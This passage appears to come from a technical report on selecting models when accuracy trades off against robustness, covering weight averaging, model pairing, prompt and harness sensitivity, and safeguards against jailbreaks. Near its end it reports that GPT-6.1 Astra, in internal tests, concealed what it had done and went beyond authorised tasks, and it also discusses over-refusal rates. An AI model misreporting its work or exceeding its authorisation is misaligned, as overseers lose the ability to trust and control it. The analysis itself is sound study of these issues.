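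Predictions made without labels also seem more reliable when the differences in accuracy are large. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found this in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, where they ranked cities and product categories by how accurately a text classifier would handle them. If this also holds for ranking candidates, these methods are better suited to a first cut than to choosing among finalists. Even for a first cut, labelling 100 of the new pictures is a sensible precaution. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for each candidate would be about 4 points, which is too large to rank similar candidates but small enough to check whether the predicted order is reversed.

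## Whether to keep strong candidates that fail robustness tests

An early robustness test will sometimes show that the candidate with the highest clean accuracy is also the most fragile. A robustness floor removes such a candidate automatically. The argument against removing it runs as follows:

1. A screen tests one candidate, with one set of settings and one training run, and reveals little about the method behind it.
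2. Developers can repair some fragile candidates for a modest loss of clean accuracy.
3. Developers rarely return to a method they have discarded.
4. An early robustness floor can therefore hide the method that would have produced the best model.

The first premise is sound. Tang's gradient boosting, for example, did far better on Nikon images at one resolution than at another. The third premise is an assumption about habits, which is plausible for a private search, where a program drops hundreds of candidates and nobody looks at them again, but weaker for published methods, which other researchers can improve. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, because there is little point in keeping a fragile candidate that nobody can repair.

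### What a fifth candidate could be worth

Suppose we add a fifth invented candidate, E, which is different from the E that illustrated weak attacks. It has 97% clean accuracy and 30% shifted accuracy. A successful repair, meaning any later change to the model or its training that makes it robust, would change these to 95.5% and 82%. The last column shows weighted accuracy with a 20% weight on shifted accuracy.

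| Candidate | Clean accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Weighted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 60 | 88.8 |
| B | 93 | 80 | 90.4 |
| C | 90 | 84 | 88.8 |
| D | 89 | 78 | 86.8 |
| E | 97 | 30 | 83.6 |
| E after repair | 95.5 | 82 | 92.8 |

E has the lowest score before repair and the highest after it, 2.4 points above B. Repaired E would be the best choice for any weight between about 3% and 73%.

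Requiring at least 50% shifted accuracy in the first round removes E. Keeping the top two candidates on clean accuracy keeps E but removes B and C, the robust candidates. The table compares these rules with a third, assuming the developer can keep two candidates and E has a one-in-four chance of being repaired.

| First-round rule | Kept | Final score if repair fails | Final score if repair works | Expected score |
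|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two on clean accuracy | E, A | 88.8 | 92.8 | 89.8 |
| Floor of 50%, then top two on clean accuracy | A, B | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Best weighted accuracy, plus best clean accuracy | B, E | 90.4 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The floor does better than ranking on clean accuracy unless the chance of repair is above 40%. The third rule beats both because it keeps B as a fallback. If E can't be repaired, the developer installs B and has lost only the effort spent trying to repair it.

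The chance to repair E is therefore worth 0.6 points, a quarter of 2.4. If a fifth of the inputs are shifted and all errors are equally harmful, that is an average of six fewer errors per 1,000 inputs. The developer has to compare this with the gain from using the same compute elsewhere. If a search for better settings would add 0.5 points to B, repairing E is the better use only if it has more than a 21% chance of working.

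The loss of clean accuracy also matters. A repair that brought E to 82% shifted accuracy but only 92.5% clean accuracy would only match B. E can therefore lose up to 4.5 points of clean accuracy, three times the loss assumed in the example, before the repair stops being useful.

### Fragility to inputs and fragility to settings

A candidate is fragile to inputs if its accuracy falls when the inputs change. A method is fragile to settings if small changes in its hyperparameters or random seed produce candidates of very different quality. Fragility to inputs is a defect of a finished model, so the developer has to change the model, whereas another training run may be enough to deal with fragility to settings.

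In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the image-text model CLIP on ImageNet with learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003. Clean accuracy differed by 0.3 points between the two, but accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8. A team that tested only the worse setting could reject fine-tuning for a fault that a different learning rate would remove.

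Random seeds can have the same effect. Suppose a method produces a robust model in one run out of five. A developer who tries one seed will reject the method 80% of the time, and one who tries three will still reject it 51% of the time. If the developer retrains the model every year, though, they will need five runs on average each time to get a robust one, and enough shifted data to recognize it, even if they have already found one good candidate.

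Retraining with several seeds, the earlier test for underspecification, also helps here if the developer varies the learning rate too. If E's accuracy on shifted data stays near 30% in every run, the model needs a more substantial fix than a new seed or learning rate.

### Averaging a fine-tuned model with its starting point

The best evidence that repair can be cheap comes from fine-tuned models. CLIP can classify pictures before any fine-tuning by comparing each picture with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Fine-tuning it on ImageNet raises clean accuracy but lowers accuracy on other kinds of picture. Wortsman and colleagues repaired this by averaging the parameters of the two versions:

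$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the parameters before and after fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ sets the mix. The table shows results for the paper's main CLIP model with $\alpha=0.5$. Shifted accuracy is the mean accuracy over five test sets, including sketches and household objects in unusual scenes.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) |
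|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of the two | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged model beat both versions on both measures. It needs no extra training and, as a single network of the same size, no extra compute to run. Averaging also removed most of the harm from a badly chosen learning rate. A developer who had rejected the fine-tuned model because of its 68.6% score could not have made the averaged model, which was the best of the three.

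The two versions make different mistakes, and each tends to be more confident on the kind of data it handles better. When developers fine-tune only the last layer, averaging the parameters is exactly the same as averaging the outputs, so the more confident version usually determines the result. This simpler procedure gained 3.3 points of accuracy on shifted data but lost 1.5 points on clean data, which is worthwhile only if robustness has a weight above 31%.

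No such identity holds when fine-tuning changes every layer. Averaging two networks that started from different random parameters usually gives accuracy no better than guessing. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from $\theta_0$ and apparently stays in a region where networks on the straight line between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ also do well. A developer who tried averaging only on separately trained networks would have good reason to reject it, even though it works very well with fine-tuning. This supports the first premise, but nobody revived a discarded method here, since researchers had averaged parameters in simpler optimization problems for decades.

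Averaging seems to need a robust starting point. CLIP already had 73.4% accuracy on shifted data, so averaging could restore an ability that fine-tuning had damaged. The fine-tuned model was also much less fragile than E, since its accuracy dropped by about 18 points and E's dropped by 67.

The results for averaging conflict when the model performs poorly before fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues report a 6.2-point gain on wildlife photographs from new cameras, although CLIP scored below 30% on them before fine-tuning. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models did better without averaging on the same collection. In the same paper, averaging improved results for every fine-tuning method tested on DomainNet, a collection of pictures in several styles, where CLIP was already strong. Differences in the networks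 or in the fine-tuning could explain the conflict. The developer can check in minutes whether averaging helps their own model, because the test requires no training.

Newer but limited evidence also suggests that models can recover performance lost in fine-tuning. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a network fine-tuned on one collection of bird pictures regained much of its ability on another after averaging. One of its scores rose from 71.6 to 82.3 on the second collection and from 91.1 to 91.5 on the first. The experiment used one seed and one network design. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) describes a repair that reweights the changes made by fine-tuning without further data. It raised accuracy on clean data and under five distribution shifts, and combining it with averaging gave better Pareto fronts than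 averaging alone.

Early versions of a model can also be worth including in an average. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged early and late versions of language models that solve mathematics problems. Versions from early in fine-tuning give more varied answers, while later ones are more often right on the first attempt, and the average combined the two strengths. This is a reason to save early versions even when they look worse than the final one, although variety is not the same as robustness.

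### Pairing a fragile model with a robust one

Attacks are a harder test, because an ordinary network usually has no robustness to restore. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) leaves the fragile network unchanged and pairs it with a robust one. The method relies on the tendency of robust networks to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. An ordinary network under attack, by contrast, can be extremely confident in a wrong answer.

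The mixture therefore ignores the fragile network's confidence and uses only its chosen answer, to which it assigns a probability of 1. It then averages this with the robust network's probabilities, giving the robust network a weight $\alpha$ of at least one half. The robust network is certain to prevail whenever its *margin*, the gap between its two highest probabilities, exceeds

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

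With $\alpha=2/3$, the threshold is one half, or 50 percentage points. Suppose that for an unaltered picture of a dog, the robust network assigns 45% to "cat" and 40% to "dog". Its margin is 5 points, so the combined answer is the fragile network's, "dog". Now suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the fragile network answers "dog". If the robust network still assigns 90% to "cat" and 5% to "dog", its margin is 85 points and the combined answer is "cat".

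Bai and colleagues also stretch the robust network's scores, using three adjustable numbers, so that high margins grow and low ones shrink. To choose the numbers, they first attack 1,000 images, which takes about one hour for CIFAR-100 and almost three for ImageNet on one graphics processor. Searching 512 combinations then takes under ten seconds on a laptop. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

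| Dataset | Fragile network (%) | Robust network (%) | Mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5 / 0 | 93.3 / 71.1 | 95.2 / 69.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.4 / 0 | 75.2 / 42.7 | 83.1 / 41.8 |
| ImageNet | 86.2 / 0 | 78.9 / 59.6 | 81.5 / 58.5 |

If robustness has a weight of 20%, the mixture beats the robust network alone by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, 6.1 on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on ImageNet. Each gain depends on a network with 0% robust accuracy, which any minimum robustness requirement would have removed. The mixture also needs the robust network, so a developer who kept only the networks with the highest clean accuracy could not build it.

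The results give less support to the idea that the best fragile candidate from a particular search is hard to replace. Bai and colleagues took their fragile networks from published work, and the tuning doesn't depend on which one they use. A developer can often download an accurate ordinary network and add it later. Keeping a fragile candidate matters more for an unusual task, where no such network is available.

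The pairing also has larger drawbacks than the repair assumed for E. Compared with the fragile network, it loses 3.3 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 8.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.7 on ImageNet. E can lose at most 4.5 points, and only the CIFAR-10 loss is within that limit. The developer also has to run both networks on every input, which on CIFAR-10 takes 25% more computation than running the robust network alone and five times as much as running the fragile one alone.

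A loss of 1.5 points of clean accuracy is an optimistic estimate for most candidates if they are adversarially trained to resist an attacker. Among the robust models that *VanillaBench* compares with an ordinary network of the same design, the smallest loss was 2.2 points on the main CIFAR-10 track and 6.9 on CIFAR-100. A loss as small as 1.5 points is possible on ImageNet, where one robust model was 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

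A repair can also make a model look more robust than it is. Using only the fragile network's answer hides the gradients that most attacks rely on. Bai and colleagues therefore attacked a substitute that exposed the gradients, then applied the altered pictures to the real mixture. When the gradients had to pass through the stretching step, measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 41.8% to 43.0%, although the model was the same. A developer should test a repaired candidate with an attack adapted to the repair, even if the original candidate has already been tested with the standard attack.

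### Combining eight language models

Combining candidates can also help when no single one is both accurate and stable. Cetinkaya and colleagues combined the predictions of eight language models, choosing each model's weight by robust satisficing, which minimizes how fast the loss grows as conditions move away from the expected ones. One of their tasks was TREC, in which a model sorts questions into six types, such as questions about people or places. They shifted the test data by raising the share of the type that was hardest for the models until the test contained only that type.

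| Model or combination | Usual mix of questions (%) | Hardest type only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 77.2 | 67.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 76.5 | 68.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 71.2 | 34.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Equal weights for all eight | 77.6 | 61.7 |
| Weights that minimize average loss | 78.5 | 67.1 |
| Robust satisficing | 77.6 | 72.0 |

Phi-4 has the highest accuracy of any single model on the usual mix but loses 10 points under the shift. GPT-OSS-20b is almost 7 points less accurate than Phi-4 on the usual mix but hardly changes under the shift. The robust satisficing combination does better than either model in both conditions. Requiring at least 70% accuracy on the hardest type would have left only GPT-OSS-20b, while keeping only the top two models on the usual mix would have removed it. Either rule would have prevented the developer from combining the two models.

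Weights that minimize average loss do 0.9 points better than robust satisficing when the mix of questions doesn't change, but 4.9 points worse on the hardest type. Robust satisficing is therefore the better choice if the result on the hardest type counts for more than about 16% of the comparison.

Other results weaken the case for keeping any particular candidate. Cetinkaya and colleagues found that removing one of the eight models usually made little difference, with average accuracy over all levels of shift falling only from 74.1% to 73.7%. Adding three weak models to the eight left it at 74.1%. Having several good models clearly helped, since random groups of two to seven averaged 70.5%.

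The gains were also small on more natural shifts, so a developer would need a good reason to run eight language models on every input. For news headlines from later years, the combination scored 78.8%, compared with 78.2% for the best single model. For detecting toxic comments, it scored 72.1%, compared with 71.6%, and on the group of comments with the lowest accuracy it only matched Phi-4, at 59.7%.

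The TREC shift changes how common each type of question is but not the questions themselves, so it provides no evidence about altered inputs. Cetinkaya and colleagues tested those separately by hiding a letter among 500 meaningless tokens (words or fragments of words). They set the weights using sequences with the letter at the end, then moved it to the middle. Robust satisficing beat average-loss weights by 6.6 points. For this test, they had replaced Gemma-3-12B with another model because Gemma could already find the letter and would have hidden the effect they wanted to study. That is reasonable for an experiment on combining fragile models, but a developer with the original eight models could simply have deployed Gemma.

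### When the repair removes the advantage

E's high clean accuracy may come from the features that fail under the shift, like the ink marks in the skin-lesion example. If so, repairing E would remove that advantage, and the repaired network might be no better than a robust candidate the developer already has.

In the earlier example with an invariant feature $x$ and a spurious feature $z$, the fragile model, $(x+z)/2$, had an error of 0.5 on clean data and 2.5 at a new source where the noise in $z$ had variance 9. Repairing the model by removing $z$ gives an error of 1 on both, but eliminates its advantage on clean data.

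Averaging the parameters of the two models gives $\tfrac34x+\tfrac14z$. If $v$ is the variance of the noise in $z$, its error is

$$\frac{9+v}{16}.$$

On clean data, where $v=1$, the error is 0.625, so the averaged model keeps three quarters of the fragile model's advantage. At the new source it is 1.125, only slightly worse than using $x$ alone. So a partial repair can be much better than a complete one. But if $v$ is 49, the averaged model has an error of 3.6, and the developer would need to give $z$ far less weight. Averaging works best when the misleading feature has become only moderately less reliable and the developer has another model that doesn't use it.

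A developer can check for this problem by comparing the repaired candidate's weighted accuracy, using the weight already chosen, with that of the best robust candidate rather than that of the unrepaired one. If repair raises E's shifted accuracy from 30% to 82% but lowers its clean accuracy to 92%, its weighted accuracy is 90.0%, which is lower than B's.

### Estimating the chance of repair

The published successes don't show how often repairs work, because researchers are more likely to publish a repair that succeeds and often choose favourable components. Bai and colleagues, for example, started with the most robust network on the leaderboard for each dataset. Looking back at methods that turned out well has the same weakness, because people tend to forget the fragile candidates that were never fixed.

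A developer can get a more useful figure by recording every attempt, including the failures. If three of the last twelve attempts on similar models succeeded, the estimated chance of success is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 57%. For E, the chance of repair would be worth between 0.1 and 1.4 points. Given such a wide range, trying a repair is justified if it takes minutes but not if it takes weeks.

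Averaging takes far less computation than adversarial training. Testing five averages, each on 1,000 clean and 1,000 shifted images, takes as much computation as about 0.07 epochs of ordinary training on 50,000 images. It makes sense to try averaging on every fine-tuned candidate that fails a test, and to save adversarial training for one or two that are clearly ahead on clean accuracy.

*Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), a study of Turkish speech recognition, followed this approach. It prepared averages at five settings of $\alpha$ alongside the fine-tuned model, in case fine-tuning had damaged performance on other recordings, but didn't need them. It also scored the models on one shifted test set without using it to rank them, which kept it as an independent check. Developers need such a set for repaired candidates too, because the images they used to choose $\alpha$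 can't also serve as an independent test of whether the repaired model meets the floor.

### Making room for fragile candidates

The simplest safeguard is to measure robustness early but apply the floor late, after trying the easy repairs. This also avoids rejecting candidates that fail only because they need more training, which would be a form of the short-horizon bias described earlier. An early floor still makes sense when a candidate that fails early is certain to fail later too, or when so many candidates are fragile that the developer doesn't have the resources to keep them. The developer can also drop candidates such as D, which another candidate beats on both measures, early unless there is reason to think they can be repaired.

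Keeping fragile candidates uses compute that could go to others. In the earlier example of successive halving with 16 candidates, the whole screen takes 48 units of training. Reserving an additional place after the first round, and training the candidate in it to the end, adds 15 units, or 31%. Stopping that candidate at 8 units would reduce the addition to 7 units. The developer could instead give E the place of the weakest survivor, which requires no extra training but risks losing a candidate that would have improved later.

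One or two reserved places are enough for most searches, and the rules for them should be set in advance. A fragile candidate might qualify if its clean accuracy is at least 2 percentage points higher than the best candidate that meets the floor, since little of a smaller lead would remain after a repair. It should lose the place after a fixed number of failed repair attempts. Without a limit, a developer who likes a method can keep finding reasons to try again.

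For every candidate that leaves the search, the developer should record the settings, the seed, the amount of training, both accuracies and the test it failed. A later developer can work out what to try from "dropped for 30% accuracy on the new camera after 2 epochs", but not from "not robust". The record also lets developers reconsider candidates if the clinic replaces the camera or lowers the floor. It is worth saving the parameters of the few candidates with the highest clean accuracy, from both before and after fine-tuning, because averaging needs both sets. A network with 230 million parameters takes up about a gigabyte in a common format.

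### Auditing the discarded candidates

Only further testing can show whether the screen discarded the right candidates, because the records show only why each one was discarded. The developer can draw a random sample of the discarded candidates, train each one fully, try the easy repairs and compare the results with the selected model. The developer should define "better" before the audit begins and test any apparent winner again on new data.

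If none of the $n$ sampled candidates is better, the highest share $q$ of better candidates that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-q)^n=0.05.$$

For ten candidates from a large pool, $q$ is 26%. So even if an audit of ten finds no successes, the screen could still be wrong about a quarter of the candidates it rejects. It takes 29 candidates to lower the limit to 10%, and 59 to lower it to 5%.

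Such an audit can take relatively little compute. Egele and colleagues screened 200 networks after one epoch of training and discarded 197. Fully training ten of the discarded networks would add about 1,000 epochs to the original 500. The total would triple to about 1,500 epochs, which is still less than a tenth of what training all 200 networks fully would require.

Random sampling can reveal that a screen makes many mistakes, but it will probably miss a single strong candidate that was wrongly rejected. If only one network among the 197 is better than the selected one, a sample of ten has a 5% chance of including it. If ten are better, the chance of including at least one is about 41%. The argument about hidden methods mostly concerns rare exceptions, so the developer should also check the candidates with high clean accuracy that failed only the robustness floor, since the exceptions are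 most likely to be among them.

A budget for ten audits could cover five random candidates and the five most accurate ones that failed the floor. Only the random five can support an estimate for the whole pool, and if none of them succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate rises to 45%. The other five test whether the floor is removing candidates like E. If two of those five beat the selected model after a quick repair, the developer should move the floor to a later round before the next search and apply the same repair to the other candidates that failed it.

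## Choosing language models and AI agents

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to written instructions, called the *prompt*. When the candidates are language models, the share of tasks a model completes with one fixed prompt replaces clean accuracy. Robustness includes whether the model still succeeds when someone rewords the prompt, changes its format or runs the model in different software. It also includes whether the model withholds help from people who want to misuse it, and the developer has to weigh this against how often the model refuses harmless requests. Some candidates are *agents*, language models that act on their own by running programs or using websites. For these, the developer also needs to know whether they do only what the user has authorised.

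### How far rewording moves scores

*State of What Art?* (2024), which made an early case against testing with a single prompt, found that paraphrasing the prompt changed both the scores of language models and their ranking. Newer measurements also show that scores change, but they conflict on whether the ranking does.

The benchmark *AlienBench* (November 2026) scores the structural novelty of what models write. It compares a baseline prompt with five handwritten rewordings. Mistral Large 4's mean score changed the most, from 5.16 with the baseline to between 5.27 and 7.97 with the rewordings, so testing with only the baseline would have given the lowest of its six scores. Some of that change may be luck, because each model gave only ten responses per rewording. For most pairs of wordings, the rankings of the models agreed more than chance would produce, but two rankings can agree that much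 and still disagree about which model is best.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased the questions in existing benchmarks. Most models scored lower on the paraphrased questions and very few scored higher, but their rankings stayed largely the same. If rewording only added noise, scores should rise about as often as they fall. The lower scores suggest that the models had partly learned the published wording, or that the paraphrases were less clear. If the models had learned the wording, published scores overestimate how well they will do on a developer's own questions, even if the scores put the candidates in roughly the right order.

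*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the prompt sensitivity to scoring. The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Many benchmarks use a program that looks for an exact answer, so a model that writes "the Netherlands" can lose a point because the answer key has "Holland". When another language model judged the answers instead, scores varied much less between templates and model rankings were more consistent.

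The wording of the judge's prompt can also change how models rank. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared four models using the same judge with five prompt wordings. On SQuAD v2, a set of reading-comprehension questions, rank positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings. GPT-4o ranged from first to third, and a Qwen model ranged from first to last. The average Kendall's τ between rankings was 0.18, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. Without ties, this means that two wordings ordered about 59% of model pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. Rankings were steadier for summaries and dialogue, although the top model still sometimes changed.

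A language model judge avoids the errors of rigid matching, but the wording of its prompt can affect which candidate scores highest. A developer should therefore settle on the judge's prompt before seeing any scores and have a person grade a sample of the answers. If rewording the prompt changes which of two candidates ranks higher, the developer has no good reason to discard either.

For models that take pictures as well as text, rewording the question does not address misleading cues in the picture. A test needs both questions with such cues and ordinary ones, because *Escaping the SpuriVerse* reports a trade-off between performance on the two.

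### Average, best and worst wording

Once a developer has scores for several wordings, the rule for combining them can determine the choice. Here are three invented models, each tested with the same five wordings of a task:

| Model | Accuracy with each wording (%) | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 92, 84, 78, 70, 56 | 76 | 92 | 56 |
| M | 84, 83, 82, 80, 66 | 79 | 84 | 66 |
| N | 78, 77, 76, 75, 74 | 76 | 78 | 74 |

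L wins on its best wording, M on the average and N on the worst.

*State of What Art?* recommends averaging a model's scores over many prompts to measure robustness, but comparing models on their best prompts to choose one for a product. Using the best prompt makes sense when the developer writes the prompt and users never change it, as in a program that sorts incoming invoices. L's failures with the other four wordings don't matter there because nobody will use those wordings. The developer still has to score the chosen prompt on new questions.

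Best-case scoring also requires a fair search for each candidate's best prompt. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI advises developers switching to GPT-6.2 Astra to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because it already writes more briefly than earlier models. A team that tests a new model with an unchanged prompt it spent months refining on its current model gives the current model an advantage.

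The average score across different phrasings suits a model whose users write their own questions. In many products, the model receives fixed instructions from the developer followed by whatever the user types. The developer can then choose the best instructions for each candidate model and average its score over different phrasings of the user's question.

Worst-case scoring suits jobs where a bad answer is dangerous or where someone may look for wording that makes the model fail. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, on which even strong open models did much worse with their worst prompts. Those prompts were often unpredictable, so a developer can't simply warn users to avoid them.

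"Worst case" can mean two quite different things, however. Let $c_{it}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly with wording $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, for $n$ questions. The accuracy with the worst single wording is

$$\min_t\;\frac1n\sum_i c_{it},$$

while the share of questions that the model gets right with every wording is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\;\min_t\,c_{it}.$$

The second measure can be far lower than the first. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with each of five wordings. If it always fails on the same questions, both measures are 80%. If its failures under different wordings are unrelated, it gets only 33% of questions right with all five. The second measure has the same form as robust accuracy against an attacker, and it's the right one when each user might happen to choose the wording that fails for their question. Both measures can only fall as the developer adds wordings,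 so the developer must test every candidate on the same set.

Estimating a model's average accuracy across prompt wordings needn't take more computation than testing one wording. Suppose a model's accuracy is about 80% and varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points. Asking 500 questions with one randomly chosen wording estimates the average with a standard error of 4.4 points. Dividing the same 500 questions among five wordings reduces the standard error to 2.5 points. This design works well for the first round of a screen, where testing only one wording could eliminate a strong candidate by bad luck. It is less useful for finding the best or worst wording, because the accuracy estimate for each wording is based on only 100 questions and has a standard error of 4 points.

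### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

The software around a language model, called a *harness*, can matter even more than the prompt. It gives the model its task, carries out the model's actions and determines how much of its earlier work the model can use at each step. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions.

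The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's own developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The results and costs in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* cover six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

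| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Provider Adapter score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard cost (thousands of dollars) | Provider Adapter cost (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
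| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

If a developer requires a score of at least 80%, Astra fails at every effort level on the Standard harness but passes at every level on the Provider Adapter. A developer who tested only on the Standard harness would reject a model that can solve nearly all of the games. If the minimum is 50%, Astra passes on the Standard harness at the three highest effort levels and fails at the other three.

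On the Standard harness, the low effort setting cost 46% more than the maximum and scored 45 points lower. A developer who expects a lower setting to make a first round cheaper should check its cost on a few tasks beforehand.

The harness can also reverse a ranking. A hypothetical model that scores 75% on both harnesses would beat Astra on the Standard harness and lose to it on the Provider Adapter. Comparisons are even more misleading when each model is run on a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, which TNW had not mentioned when it published the comparison. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra led by 55 points instead of 92.

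OpenAI had complained about the same problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled Sol's scores. OpenAI has an interest in the harness that gives its model higher scores, but the later ARC Prize results support its view that these settings make a large difference.

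ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, with each model responsible for its own notes. The Provider Adapter measures what a customer can get from a model with its developer's own tools. For someone choosing a model to install, the best test is the harness they will use. If they don't know which harness they will use, the gap between the two scores is a measure of fragility. The gap between Astra's best scores is about 37 points, which is very large.

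Even a small software change may bring such a gap back. Search Engine Journal notes that, starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's interface drops the record of a model's earlier reasoning when the customer's program edits the conversation history or switches to an older model. If a company tests a model with this record intact and then installs it in an application that edits earlier turns, the system it uses differs from the one it tested.

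### The price of resisting misuse

A language model that refuses every request is perfectly resistant to misuse, so a model's resistance means little unless we also know how often it refuses harmless requests. Safeguards can also require extra computation, which raises the developer's costs for ordinary requests as well as dangerous ones.

Anthropic has published figures for how much one of its safeguards increases refusals and computation. The safeguard uses classifiers, separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs, to stop *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get a model to give prohibited help across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version was similarly robust on artificial test data and raised the refusal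 rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic later reported that the safeguard required 23.7% more computation and that participants in a public challenge had found one universal jailbreak.

Whether a safeguard is worth the harmless requests it refuses depends on how common and how harmful misuse is. Suppose 100 requests in every million are serious attempts at misuse that would otherwise succeed, and the safeguard stops 80 of them but also refuses about 3,800 harmless requests, or about 48 for each attempt it stops. Those refusals are easy to justify if the attempts concern biological weapons, but much harder to justify if they concern mildly offensive jokes.

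*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a successor that refuses 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests per million. If it stopped the same 80 attempts, the number of refusals per attempt stopped would fall to about six. Lightweight classifiers check all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more computation and consider each response in the context of the whole conversation. This takes a fortieth of the computation of the researchers' own baseline, a single classifier that checks whole exchanges.

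Dividing the original 23.7% by 40 would be wrong, because the 23.7% belongs to a different system. The refusal figures aren't strictly comparable either, since 0.38 points is an increase in refusals of harmless queries and 0.05% is the refusal rate across all traffic. The change is still encouraging, because Anthropic describes the new system as both more robust and less prone to refuse than the old one. As with adversarial training, some of the early drawbacks came from the method and were avoidable.

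A model may also refuse some groups of users far more often than its average refusal rate. A safeguard against biological weapons probably refuses biologists more often than people asking for recipes, so one that refuses 0.05% of all traffic could refuse a much larger share of a university laboratory's questions. A developer with specialist users should collect several hundred of their legitimate requests and count how many each candidate model refuses.

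In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, with safer handling of unsafe requests and fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless ones. The later GPT-6.2 looks more like a trade-off. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that the version released in ChatGPT in November 2026 resists jailbreaks better, but that unnecessary refusals rose slightly in tests with difficult requests. OpenAI measured these results on its own tests, so a customer comparing models from different companies would have to run the same set of requests through all of them.

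### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

An agent can complete its task and still be unacceptable because of how it did so. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

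These failures concerned deception and authorised scope, not lost accuracy on reworded, corrupted or otherwise perturbed inputs, so the case is not evidence about robustness in the sense used for classifiers. It is relevant because OpenAI rejected a capable model that did not meet a minimum standard.

The model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports progress on "model laziness", the tendency to make less effort when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that there is a trade-off in anything involving safety and alignment, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on communicating its work. Enough extra persistence could have made up for the unauthorised actions under a weighted score, but not under a floor. The press reports give no scores or pass mark, so outsiders can't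 tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI set the standard before seeing the results.

Persistence and restraint may conflict directly, because a model that keeps looking for ways to finish a task has more chances to exceed its authority. Customers can shift this balance through prompts. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.2 Astra warns that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The guide suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and continue, but to check before doing anything irreversible. In an automated test with nobody to reply, waiting counts as failure, so screening only on completed tasks can favour agents that never ask for confirmation.

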